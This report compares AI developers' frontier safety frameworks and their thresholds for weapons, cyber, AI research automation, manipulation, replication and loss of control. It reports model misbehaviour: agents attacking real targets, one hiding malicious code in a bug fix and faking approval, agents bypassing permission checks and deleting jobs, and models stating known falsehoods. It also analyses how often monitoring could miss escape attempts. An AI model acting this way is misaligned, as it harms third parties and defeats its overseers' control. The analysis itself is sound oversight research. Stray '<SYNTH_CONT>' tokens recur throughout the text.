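Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons and OpenAI's High level largely overlap. They cover almost the same actors, but Anthropic's wording requires help with deploying a weapon, whereas OpenAI's covers only creating one. A model that could guide a chemistry graduate through making a toxic agent, but not through releasing it, would cross OpenAI's threshold and could stay below Anthropic's. A model that helped someone obtain a finished weapon and use it could cross Anthropic's threshold and stay below OpenAI's.

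Google sorts people by resources, while the other two companies sort them mainly by skill. A virologist with no money has few resources but isn't a novice, so a model that helped only such people could cross Google's critical level without crossing OpenAI's High. Google's framework also doesn't describe its reference scenarios, so outsiders can't easily tell how much help would reach the critical level.

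Google's tracked level has the lowest bar for severity. A model that made small poisonings more likely might reach that level and none of the other five. OpenAI's High level is harder to place on this scale because its threshold includes no death toll. The figure in the table comes from OpenAI's general definition of severe harm, and someone who read only the threshold could reasonably choose a lower figure.

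The thresholds for the most advanced weapons differ more. OpenAI's Critical level has two branches. The first covers a model that enables an expert to develop a new agent. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires more, because the model has to supply the missing expertise for every relevant step from design to dissemination. A model connected to laboratory equipment that made a known, regulated pathogen without human help would cross OpenAI's second branch, but not Anthropic's threshold, because the pathogen isn't new.

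Their severity levels differ too. OpenAI measures severity against the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's "Class A" list of dangerous agents, while Anthropic measures it against the toll of COVID-19. The "Class A" list includes anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. A new agent of that kind could kill a great many people without coming close to COVID-19's toll.

Google has no second, higher level for experts or novel agents. Its critical level might cover the team that Anthropic describes, depending on what Google means by "medium" resources. Several million dollars is a lot for a terrorist cell but little for a government. If Google classed such a team as well resourced, a model that helped only teams like it would reach Anthropic's threshold but not Google's.

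The difference between the baselines of 2021, 2023 and no generative AI matters little for the newest models, because they are far ahead of anything from 2023. It could matter for a small, cheap model. If such a model only matched the best systems of 2023, it would add nothing by the standard of Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, but it could still be a meaningful improvement on the tools of 2021.

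OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capabilities. OpenAI rated both models, Astra and Sol, as High, according to passages Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz doubts that either deserves the Critical rating but isn't confident.

High overlaps heavily with Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, so both models have probably crossed that threshold too, though someone would have to check that they can help with deploying weapons. The High rating doesn't show whether they have crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It is also mainly evidence about biology, because OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and also uses their results as indicators for chemical weapons.

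### Automated AI research

The thresholds for automated AI research are harder to compare, because some measure what a model can do and others measure how fast the whole field or company is progressing.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers | Its own staff | Cost within a factor of five |
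| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | The expected rate and the fastest extended rate without significant AI help | The trend points to further acceleration |
| OpenAI, High | The model is worth a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant to every researcher | Its researchers in 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time | The pace of 2024 | For the faster pace, several months' duration |
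| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates | None |
| Google, automation | The model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | The cost of that team | Roughly equal cost |

Anthropic describes a doubled rate of progress as two normal years of progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling that input doesn't necessarily double progress.

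OpenAI's High level concerns the help a model gives researchers, which is only one input to progress. A company could give every researcher an excellent assistant and still have its progress limited by a shortage of chips, so a model can reach OpenAI's High level without meeting Anthropic's acceleration test. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly with a High rating for self-improvement, and that Sol falls short of that level. Astra's rating alone doesn't show whether it would cross Anthropic's or Google's thresholds.

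Anthropic had to decide on a version of this case in July 2026. Its staff had asked about AI tools making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, while the overall pace stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. Anthropic decided this wouldn't cross its threshold, because the existing trend might simply continue. It would probably not cross Google's acceleration level either, which requires progress to be faster than in the past, but it could well cross OpenAI's High level. In the same revision, Anthropic conceded that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", or turn into something measurable.

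The acceleration tests also start from different baselines, so which one is stricter can change. Suppose the pace of AI progress in 2024 was 1. The faster-pace branch of OpenAI's Critical level then requires a pace of 5. If the fastest extended pace without much help from AI was 1.5, and Anthropic expected nothing faster, Anthropic's threshold is twice that, or 3. A pace of 4 would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. But if extra computing power alone had already raised the pace to 3, Anthropic's threshold would rise to 6, and a pace of 5.5 would cross only OpenAI's. These numbers are invented, and the two companies don't measure progress in quite the same way.

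The thresholds for full automation also differ. A model that could replace all of a company's researchers, but at three times their cost, would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google's. A model that cheaply replaced the people who make AI more capable, but couldn't do safety research, could meet Google's threshold but would not meet Anthropic's, which covers every research scientist and engineer. OpenAI's threshold, a superhuman scientist, has no stated cost limit.

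The companies' thresholds can also differ in timing. A model meets Anthropic's acceleration test if the company expects it to double the pace of progress, whereas it reaches Google's acceleration level only once it has sped up progress. A new model that seemed certain to double the pace could therefore meet Anthropic's test before anyone had used it much, but reach Google's level only months later.

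Each company also measures against its own staff or its own pace, so the same model might cross a threshold at one company and not at another. This makes outside checks difficult. Google says it may use information about its own progress to judge these levels, since it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. For self-improvement, OpenAI requires the specific safeguard of stronger security at its High level and, at its Critical level, the same halt to development as for cyberattacks. Google recommends tighter protection of a model's weights at each of its two levels and requires a review of risky internal uses. A low threshold with light consequences may reduce risk less than a high one with heavy consequences, so the crosswalk should record both the threshold and its consequences.

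The baseline years and levels in OpenAI's rows may change when the company finishes rewriting its framework.

### Two earlier attempts at a common vocabulary

Instead of comparing categories in pairs, researchers can merge them all into one list. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, a 2024 paper by researchers at several American universities and two companies, merges the risks named in eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers went through every line by hand, picked out each named risk and reworded it so that shared risks matched across documents. They used no language models, to avoid invented entries. This produced 314 detailed categories, which they grouped into 45, then 16 and finally four.

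Professional advice is a good example. OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical and financial advice without review by a qualified person. Google's policy for its Gemma models banned unlicensed practice in those fields and in accounting, as well as misleading claims of expertise in areas such as government services. The researchers merged the three shared fields and kept accounting and government services as separate categories. A single heading such as "bad advice" would have hidden the overlap between the two policies.

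The merged list made it possible to compare Chinese companies with Western ones, and companies with governments. It also showed that company policies covered some risks more often than others. More than 10 of the 13 sets of policies covered each of the three main kinds of attack on computer security, but only six covered the unsafe operation of autonomous systems.

Most of the parts lost in the merger matter for thresholds. The researchers deliberately left out responsible scaling policies and preparedness frameworks because they wanted company prohibitions they could compare with binding law. Acceptable-use policies mainly list what users may not do, so they are unlikely to cover a model that sabotages its own developer. A category such as malware is also the same whether the user is an amateur or an intelligence service. A later benchmark built on these categories has the same limits.

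The coverage scores also need careful interpretation. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the 45 mid-level categories, with a passing mention counting as half a category. A company could therefore lower its score by writing a shorter policy, even if it enforced the same rules. Some of the extra coverage is also undesirable. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* points out that Chinese rules against "subverting state power" amount to censorship, yet they add to the number of risks a policy covers.

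The Frontier Model Forum merged far fewer documents and covered only severe risks. Its 2025 report found emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN, advanced cyber threats and "advanced autonomous behavior". Its most useful contribution is to distinguish enabling capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do before safeguards, from acceptable deployment thresholds, which concern whether the remaining risk is low enough once safeguards are in place. That distinction explains why Meta's "High" doesn't match OpenAI's, since Meta rates outcomes in a planned release and OpenAI rates capabilities.

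The three domains are less useful. "Advanced autonomous behavior" covers both a model that pursues its own goals and one that speeds up AI research, although OpenAI had split its own broad autonomy category only two months earlier. The consensus is also looser than the list suggests, because the Forum says only that each member's framework includes at least two of the three domains. The Forum and OpenAI both consider severity, but on different scales. The Forum's example of large-scale economic damage is tens of billions of dollars, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and injured nobody would fit the Forum's description but not OpenAI's definition.

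## Telling a missing risk from a different name

When a risk is absent from a laboratory's list, the laboratory may have another word for it, keep it in another document, have decided to leave it out, or never have thought of it. Four questions, asked in this order, help to separate these explanations:

1. Does a broader category on the same list include the risk?
2. Does another document from the same laboratory list it?
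3. Has the laboratory given a reason for leaving it out?
4. Does the laboratory act on the risk anyway?

The questions are ordered from the easiest evidence to find to the hardest. The first two require only the company's current documents. A reason may be in a changelog from years earlier. Evidence of conduct comes from release decisions, restrictions and incidents, which outsiders often know about only second-hand.

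To tell whether a broader category already covers a risk that seems to be missing, it helps to imagine a concrete event, such as an amateur shutting down a hospital network with a model's help, and check whether the category includes it. The check should extend to the category's threshold, because a heading can name a risk that no threshold covers.

If a broader category covers the whole risk, the lists differ only in naming and the search can stop. If the risk appears only in another of the company's documents, the company knows about it, but its commitments there may be weaker or stronger. If the company gave a reason for leaving the risk out, the omission was a choice, which others can dispute. If the company already acts to address the risk, it takes the risk seriously, but it can drop a practice it never promised to keep. Calling the omission an oversight is justified only if none of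 these four conditions holds.

### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its category for misaligned AI covers only a small part of that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes in that category models that insert and exploit security flaws on their own while working inside an organisation. The category doesn't apply when a criminal asks a model for an exploit and gets one, because the model is doing what its user wants.

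An incident in July 2026 illustrates the difference between a missing risk and one listed under a different name. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with access to the live internet. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of Anthropic's second Risk Report. Anthropic's Mythos 5, running without its normal safeguards, took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

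Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" mainly because of these runs, although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". The August report has no chapter or rating for cyber risk, so the attacks affected a rating only because the models had acted on their own initiative. The same attacks ordered by a user would not have fit any category in the report.

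Two other Anthropic documents do list the risk. The Frontier Compliance Framework, released on 19 December 2025 according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), covers cyber offence. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also proposed rules for governments to impose on frontier developers. The rules cover four risks: offensive cyber operations, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Developers would have to assess each one in a public risk report at least every six months. Anthropic's own Risk Report, two months later, would not have met that requirement.

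The policy contains no specific reason for leaving cyber out. The closest thing to one is an appendix to the February Risk Report, where Anthropic sets out its criteria for choosing which threats to prioritise:

- The potential damage and its likelihood are both high.
- AI clearly adds to the risk that other technologies already create.
- The scenario survives a comparison with history, so attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past get lower priority unless AI is likely to change the pattern.
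- Secondary considerations also count, such as whether work on the threat would help with others and how hard it is to get early warning.

For the first criterion, Anthropic sometimes estimates expected damage by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its size and adding the results. In an invented example, a cyberattack has a 20% chance of killing 200 people and an engineered pandemic has a 0.01% chance of killing 10 million. The expected deaths are 40 for the cyberattack and 1,000 for the pandemic, so the pandemic ranks far higher even though the cyberattack is 2,000 times as likely. This kind of reasoning would push cyberattacks down the list.

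Anthropic has also raised its threshold for a catastrophe. Its first policy, in 2023, gave the examples of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is almost exactly what OpenAI now means by severe harm. The current policy's examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that cut off a country's electricity for a month could meet the 2023 definition but not the current one. The June proposal uses a definition in line with California's, which starts at about 50 deaths, so Anthropic can consistently include cyber risks there and exclude them from its policy.

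In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August document, Mowshowitz finds it odd to exclude cyberattacks. He understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice.

In practice Anthropic does treat hacking as a risk. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, it gave access to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it released Mythos 5, the less restricted version of its next model, only to trusted partners. The public version, Fable 5, blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

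The system card for Mythos Preview, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, attributes the restricted release to something other than the requirements of Anthropic's main safety policy. The commenter was disputing the interpretation of that passage as an admission that the policy had failed to control the release. The passage could also mean that Anthropic saw a specific danger the policy was never meant to cover. Both readings fit the fact that Anthropic made what looks like a cautious decision without the policy requiring it.

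A published threshold lets outsiders compare a company's response to a risk with a rule it set in advance, as OpenAI's handling of Astra shows. More than a year before Astra was tested, OpenAI had published a framework rule requiring safeguards during the development of a model with Critical capability. After a few days of testing, the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's network access and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training.

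A threshold still leaves room for judgement. Mowshowitz expects laboratories to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even when it technically hasn't, and to change the threshold when a model crosses it harmlessly. If he is right, a laboratory's conduct is a better guide than its list. But a threshold is meant to settle the response before a company has a finished model and a commercial reason to release it.

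Anthropic has deliberately excluded cyberattacks from its policy and manages them elsewhere. The crosswalk cell should point to the compliance framework, with a note that Anthropic doesn't rate the risk in its Risk Reports.

### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Google added harmful manipulation to its own list that September. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the addition as a way of putting into practice Google's research on how generative AI manipulates people. Google now describes a dangerous level of this ability, including manipulation that builds up over a person's interactions with a model.

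OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework, and no broader category includes it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings under the framework with each frontier release, but because of the removal, that promise no longer covers persuasion.

The risk returned 13 months later in OpenAI's legal framework, under the name "harmful manipulation". The entry is much less detailed than the others. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but says its work on manipulation is still at an early stage. The entry refers to "this risk tier", but no tier appears under the heading. OpenAI prefers to rely on monitoring after release.

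Relying on monitoring has real drawbacks. It finds a campaign only after the campaign has started, and victims of manipulation rarely know they have been manipulated. It also works only on services that the company runs, so if someone steals a model's weights, OpenAI can't see what the thief does with them. And without a level like Google's, no test result can require OpenAI to act before a release.

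OpenAI says influence operations are a problem of the whole system in which people use a model. A persuasive post may be ordinary political speech, but publishing it from a thousand fake accounts is an influence operation, and a test of the model would show only that it can write the post. Anthropic has come to a similar view of other dangers. According to ai.rud.is, it plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because hacking campaigns and weapons projects can consist of requests that each look harmless.

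This answer is convincing for coordinated campaigns but much less so for manipulation within a single long conversation, which researchers can study before release with volunteers or simulated users. Google's definition clearly includes this kind of manipulation. OpenAI's definition starts with the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples, so the argument for monitoring fits the examples better than the whole definition.

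Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, but by 23 July 2026 it listed harmful manipulation among the risks the framework covers. Either Anthropic added the risk in the meantime or the first announcement left it out. The doubtful "not listed" cell in the main table should therefore become "listed". With that change, every risk in the table appears in at least one of Anthropic's two documents and at least one of OpenAI's. The framework's coverage of manipulation may also explain why Anthropic's September system card refers to a manipulation threshold that the voluntary policy doesn't contain.

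OpenAI deliberately excluded manipulation from its voluntary framework, for a reason that is valid for part of the risk. All three companies now list manipulation somewhere, but readers can learn little from the shared heading about what each company will do. Google has a threshold at which it must act, while OpenAI has a plan to monitor for problems.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Google covers nuclear and radiological weapons in its CBRN category, so the first step settles the question for Google. OpenAI lists them without any tier or threshold, and Anthropic lists them only in its compliance framework.

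OpenAI gives two reasons for its treatment. First, nuclear weapons are hard to build because they require fissile material and specialised equipment as well as knowledge. Second, much of that knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI plans to work with national security officials on how to assess the risk.

How much testing matters depends on which of these reasons applies. It matters less if physical barriers keep the risk low whatever a model knows. If secrecy is the obstacle, testing may matter a great deal, but a government has to take part, because OpenAI's staff can't write a realistic exam on weapon design without knowing the answers, and they couldn't publish the exam even if they did.

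The secrecy argument is sound for nuclear weapons but much weaker for radiological ones, which OpenAI groups with them. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. It needs no fissile material or nuclear weapon design, and the radioactive sources it could use are in hospitals and factories. These sources are hard to obtain and dangerous to handle, but those barriers differ from the ones OpenAI describes. A crosswalk should give radiological weapons their own row, because readers of a combined row may miss that a good reason for leaving nuclear risks untested is a poor one for radiological risks.

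Anthropic's record is harder to follow. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its policy added a second CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Less than a year later, the February 2026 rewrite dropped nuclear and radiological weapons without explanation. Anthropic may have applied the criteria in the February Risk Report and concluded that a chatbot adds little to the existing risk if materials are the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon, but this is a guess.

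Anthropic's advice to governments narrowed in the same way. In December 2025 the company still recommended a federal law covering all four kinds of CBRN harm, along with harm from misaligned AI. Its June 2026 proposal mentions biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, and adds cyberattacks and automated research.

A laboratory's conduct is little help in telling whether it has left out nuclear weapons or covered them under a different name. Anything it learned by working with a government on nuclear weapons would probably be classified, so its public silence is weak evidence that no such work has happened. The laboratory could still disclose that a government agency had tested its model and whether the result had changed the model's safeguards.

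Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has overlooked nuclear weapons. OpenAI chose its treatment of them deliberately and for a good reason, while Anthropic moved the risk to another document without explaining why. Neither company has published a reason that applies to radiological weapons.

### Autonomous replication

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. The current version mentions autonomous replication only in its changelog. The changelog and the Risk Reports show where Anthropic moved it.

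| Date | Where Anthropic put replication | What followed if a model had the ability |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A threshold | Stronger safeguards |
| October 2024 | A checkpoint for autonomous capabilities | More evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards |
| February 2026 | A pathway in the Risk Report's chapter on sabotage | Nothing automatic; the company argues that the risk is low |
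| August 2026 | The same pathway, in a chapter on misalignment | Nothing automatic; the company argues that the risk is low |

Anthropic said of its October 2024 change that it had chosen replication as a trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It then decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not call for the next level of safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic thought could cause rapid and unpredictable progress.

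The February 2026 rewrite of the policy removed the checkpoint too. Only a pathway called "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" remains, one of eight ways Anthropic thinks a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that self-exfiltration means a model obtains its own weights and runs itself on outside computers, beyond its developer's control. A related pathway covers a model that hides inside Anthropic's own systems.

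Part of the mismatch is a naming difference, because a search for "replication" in the current policy finds the changelog's note on the old threshold but nothing that leads to the pathway. But the pathway is also narrower than the ability it replaced, since it concerns a misaligned model that escapes from its developer. It would not cover a model that replicates on its user's orders, such as one whose weights were stolen by a criminal who told it to spread and earn money. OpenAI keeps Autonomous Replication and Adaptation as a separate research category, which can include that case.

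The consequence has changed even more than the definition. A threshold depends on whether a model can replicate, which testers can determine by experiment. The pathway concerns whether replication is likely to cause a catastrophe despite monitoring and other safeguards. That is arguably the more important question, but the answer depends on how well the safeguards work.

Anthropic argues that it would probably stop an escape before catastrophic harm occurred. Mowshowitz isn't convinced and points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after events at OpenAI.

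The monitoring figures support some of this doubt. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic checks all of one type of output from its most common agent tools but samples some other internal traffic at only 0.2%. At that rate, if each action has the same independent chance of being sampled, the chance that the sample includes at least one of ten attempts is about 2% (1 − 0.998¹⁰), and it would take about 350 attempts to reach 50%. A model needs to escape only once, although other security controls might stop it even if this monitoring didn't.

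Anthropic moved replication into a broader category and gave a reason for the first step in this change, which was replacing the threshold with a checkpoint. The risk is still on its list in a narrower form. The crosswalk should record Anthropic's pathway as narrower than OpenAI's category and note that the pathway has no threshold.

### Loss of control

Five terms refer to the idea that humans might lose control of an AI system. They differ because they describe different stages of the same problem: a cause inside the model, an ability, an action, or the final outcome.

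| Term | Where it appears | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Anthropic's Risk Report, February 2026 | A model that tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions from inside, on purpose or by accident, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely | Attacks on outsiders |
| Misalignment | Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 | Processing inside a model that a reasonable person who fully understood it would clearly object to | Honest mistakes |
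| Undermining Safeguards | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Acts against oversight, such as deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code | Harm that leaves the safeguards intact |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Google's Frontier Safety Framework | The ability to understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight | Whether the model tends to use that ability, and open defiance |
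| Loss of control | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Humans' inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whatever the cause | Harm from a model that people can still control |

The July attack on the open-source project shows how much the choice of term matters. The attack counts as misalignment because a reasonable person would object to it. It doesn't fit the February definition of sabotage well, because the model targeted a stranger's project and not the organisation it was working in. It is evidence of stealth, since the model disguised its code and faked an approval. It is poor evidence of undermining safeguards in OpenAI's sense, which concerns oversight of the model itself. Whether humans had lost control depends on whether the testers could still have stopped the run.

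For a while, Anthropic used "sabotage" and "misalignment" as two names for one risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described itself as a report on misalignment risk. The February Risk Report has a chapter on sabotage, but Anthropic called its April report on Mythos Preview an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and the August report has a chapter on misalignment. The eight pathways stayed essentially the same, though "undermining" replaced "sabotage" in several of their names. By July the policy's heading was "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but the text below it still referred to sabotage.

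The scope changed along with the name. In February, Anthropic counted a model that "inadvertently" altered the results of safety research as part of the threat, and listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes. The August report excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to Mowshowitz. Someone who treated the two chapters as equivalent because their pathways match would miss that accidents are no longer included.

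Accidents may be among the more likely ways for control to fail. Mowshowitz cites the events at OpenAI that led to its models hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that account, most of the harm was incidental to what the models were trying to do, and it included corruption of the training process. A definition that requires objectionable intent can miss such harm even inside a laboratory's most sensitive systems.

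Anthropic has had a similar problem on a smaller scale. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led it to launch further agents that skipped the permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nobody was monitoring those agents. If Anthropic is right, the deletion was a mistake and falls outside its definition of misalignment. Otherwise the event belongs in the chapter, but the available evidence can't settle this because the definition depends on the model's motives.

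A company could reasonably separate mistakes from scheming, because the two need different remedies. Better training in the task may fix carelessness but do nothing about bad motives. Mistakes also tend to be visible, whereas a model with bad motives may hide what it does. But a company that separates them needs another category for serious mistakes, and Anthropic's four categories don't include one.

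Google's labels have also changed. Flynn and colleagues explain that before September 2025, Google's approach to misalignment was exploratory and centred on warning levels for when a model starts to reason deceptively. The revision that month added procedures for models that accelerate AI research, because such models could act without direction and laboratories would probably build them into their own development work. It also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of these models. Google therefore treats powerful research models partly as a control problem.

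Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required a case about misalignment only when a model crossed a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but found a crossing increasingly hard to rule out and published a sabotage report anyway. Anyone comparing headings in 2025 would have found no misalignment threshold at Anthropic, even though crossing the research threshold would have required the company to address misalignment.

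OpenAI's term "loss of control" is the broadest because it doesn't depend on why control fails. OpenAI's tiers are narrower than this definition, because each one combines how capable a model is with how well it can deceive or evade oversight. At the middle tier, a model matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably escape detection. A model that was far better than any expert but hid nothing wouldn't fit neatly into any tier, and neither would a mediocre model that was very good at hiding. Deleting jobs by mistake requires neither expert ability nor deception, so an accident like that could fit the definition without reaching a tier that OpenAI would worry about.

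Only the change from "sabotage" to "misalignment" was mainly a difference in name, and the scope has since narrowed. The other terms overlap, so a result for one is weak evidence for the rest. A crosswalk should replace the single column for misalignment or loss of control with at least four rows: a model's ability to evade oversight, its tendency to do so, its escape from the developer's systems, and serious harm it causes by mistake. The row for mistakes will have the fewest entries of the four.

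## Checking whether a listed risk is tested

A company that lists a risk may have only mentioned it in a policy, defined it carefully without testing for it, tested for it every month without publishing anything, or had outsiders check its results. Each cell of the crosswalk therefore needs a second entry recording how far the company has gone beyond naming the risk.

### A five-step scale

| Step | Evidence that earns it |
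|---|---|
| 1. Named | A framework or compliance document lists the risk |
| 2. Given a threshold | The document states a level of capability or risk, and what the company must do when a model reaches it |
| 3. Tested | The company describes a test and identifies the model that took it |
| 4. Result published | The company publishes a finding about that model |
| 5. Checked by an outside party | People outside the company ran tests or examined its evidence, and their conclusion is public |

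Step 2 requires both a level and a consequence for reaching it. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks qualifies because a model at that level needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI's entry on manipulation has no levels, so it doesn't qualify.

A rating such as "low" is enough for step 4, but a score is much more useful because it can show how close the model came to the threshold. It helps to record in the cell whether the company published a rating or a score.

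A test doesn't satisfy step 5 just because outsiders built it. Researchers in Berkeley led the work on ExploitGym, but when Anthropic runs it, the company decides how to run it and what to publish. A review by the model itself doesn't count either, though Anthropic includes one by Claude in both its August 2026 Risk Report and its September system card.

Companies often skip steps, testing for many risks that have no threshold and for some that no framework names. A high score means only that evidence exists. An outside reviewer may still find that evidence poor, as METR has done more than once.

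### Scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's newest models as, again, one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's column below combines the September card for version 5.1 with what Mowshowitz reports from the November card. OpenAI's column covers GPT-6 Astra, from September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November. Google's column uses the company's framework and one outside assessment, but does not include test results for Gemini 4, its newest model. All the scores are minimums, since companies may test more than they publish, but Google's are the most likely to be too low.

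| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cyber offence | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Automated AI research | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Misalignment or loss of control | 5 | 4 (5 for early 2026) | 2 (5 for early 2026) |
| Harmful manipulation | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The scores for early 2026 come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It covered 16 February to 16 March. GPT-6 Astra came out almost six months later, so the pilot provides no evidence about that model. An outside check goes out of date as quickly as the model it covers, so the cell should give the dates of both the check and the model.

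OpenAI's 4 for misalignment doesn't reflect its weak second step, where most of its tiers for loss of control are still exploratory. Its misalignment test results also need dates. OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment tests in the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September, nearly three weeks after publishing it, and added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Someone who compared Astra's original scores with a later model's scores on the new tests might mistake a difference between the tests for a difference between the models.

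METR and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did most of the outside checks behind Anthropic's three 5s. The September card has sections on external testing for automated research and for cyber safeguards, but none in its part on chemical and biological weapons. All eight companies in the main table list those weapons, making them the risk the companies agree on most, but outsiders have visibly done more checking on other risks.

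The table has the least information on nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic names both in its compliance framework, but the weapons tests in its September card cover only chemistry and biology. Of the risks in the table, Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on manipulation, for which Anthropic has a threshold and a published result and OpenAI has only a heading.

### Risks that the cards test but the frameworks omit

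System cards also cover many risks that frameworks leave to other policies. For each of the main ones, the table shows how Anthropic's September card handles it and the closest entry in the eight companies' frameworks.

| Risk | Tests in Anthropic's September card | Nearest framework entry |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | A separate set of evaluations | None |
| Self-harm and disordered eating | Separate evaluations for each | None |
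| Bias | Political even-handedness, and a question-answering benchmark for bias | NVIDIA's "unlawful discrimination at scale" |
| Prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent | Attacks on coding, computer-use and browser agents, some by outside testers | None |
| Dishonesty and invented facts | Factual questions, and tests of honesty under pressure | xAI's measure of lying under pressure |
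| Model welfare | Automated interviews, task preferences and signs of distress in training and use | None |
| Emotional reliance on the model | No section of its own | Google's harmful manipulation, in part |

These risks reach step 4 without passing through steps 1 and 2, so a bad result has no fixed consequence under the company's framework. Mythos 5.1 did worse than recent Claude models on some of these tests. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often, and it more readily followed instructions to state things it knew were false when it judged the falsehoods fairly harmless. Anthropic published both findings and released the model. That may well have been right, but there is no published threshold, so outsiders can't check how much worse the results would have had to be to delay the release.

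Emotional reliance is the clearest gap in the table. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day and drops their friends might never mention suicide or an eating disorder, so tests of how a model handles those subjects could miss the harm. Google's manipulation category includes influence that builds up over many interactions, but only when someone misuses the model and the harm is severe.

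Even when Anthropic and OpenAI test for the same risk, they don't always report the same tests. For cyberattacks, both use ExploitBench and ExploitGym. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's results, also gives scores for SEC-Bench Pro and for SRE-Bench, which measures whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Neither has a section in Anthropic's September card. Anthropic's tests on Firefox and OSS-Fuzz are missing from noze's list. Only the shared tests allow a direct comparison. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of the problems and Fable 5.1 solved 30.4%.

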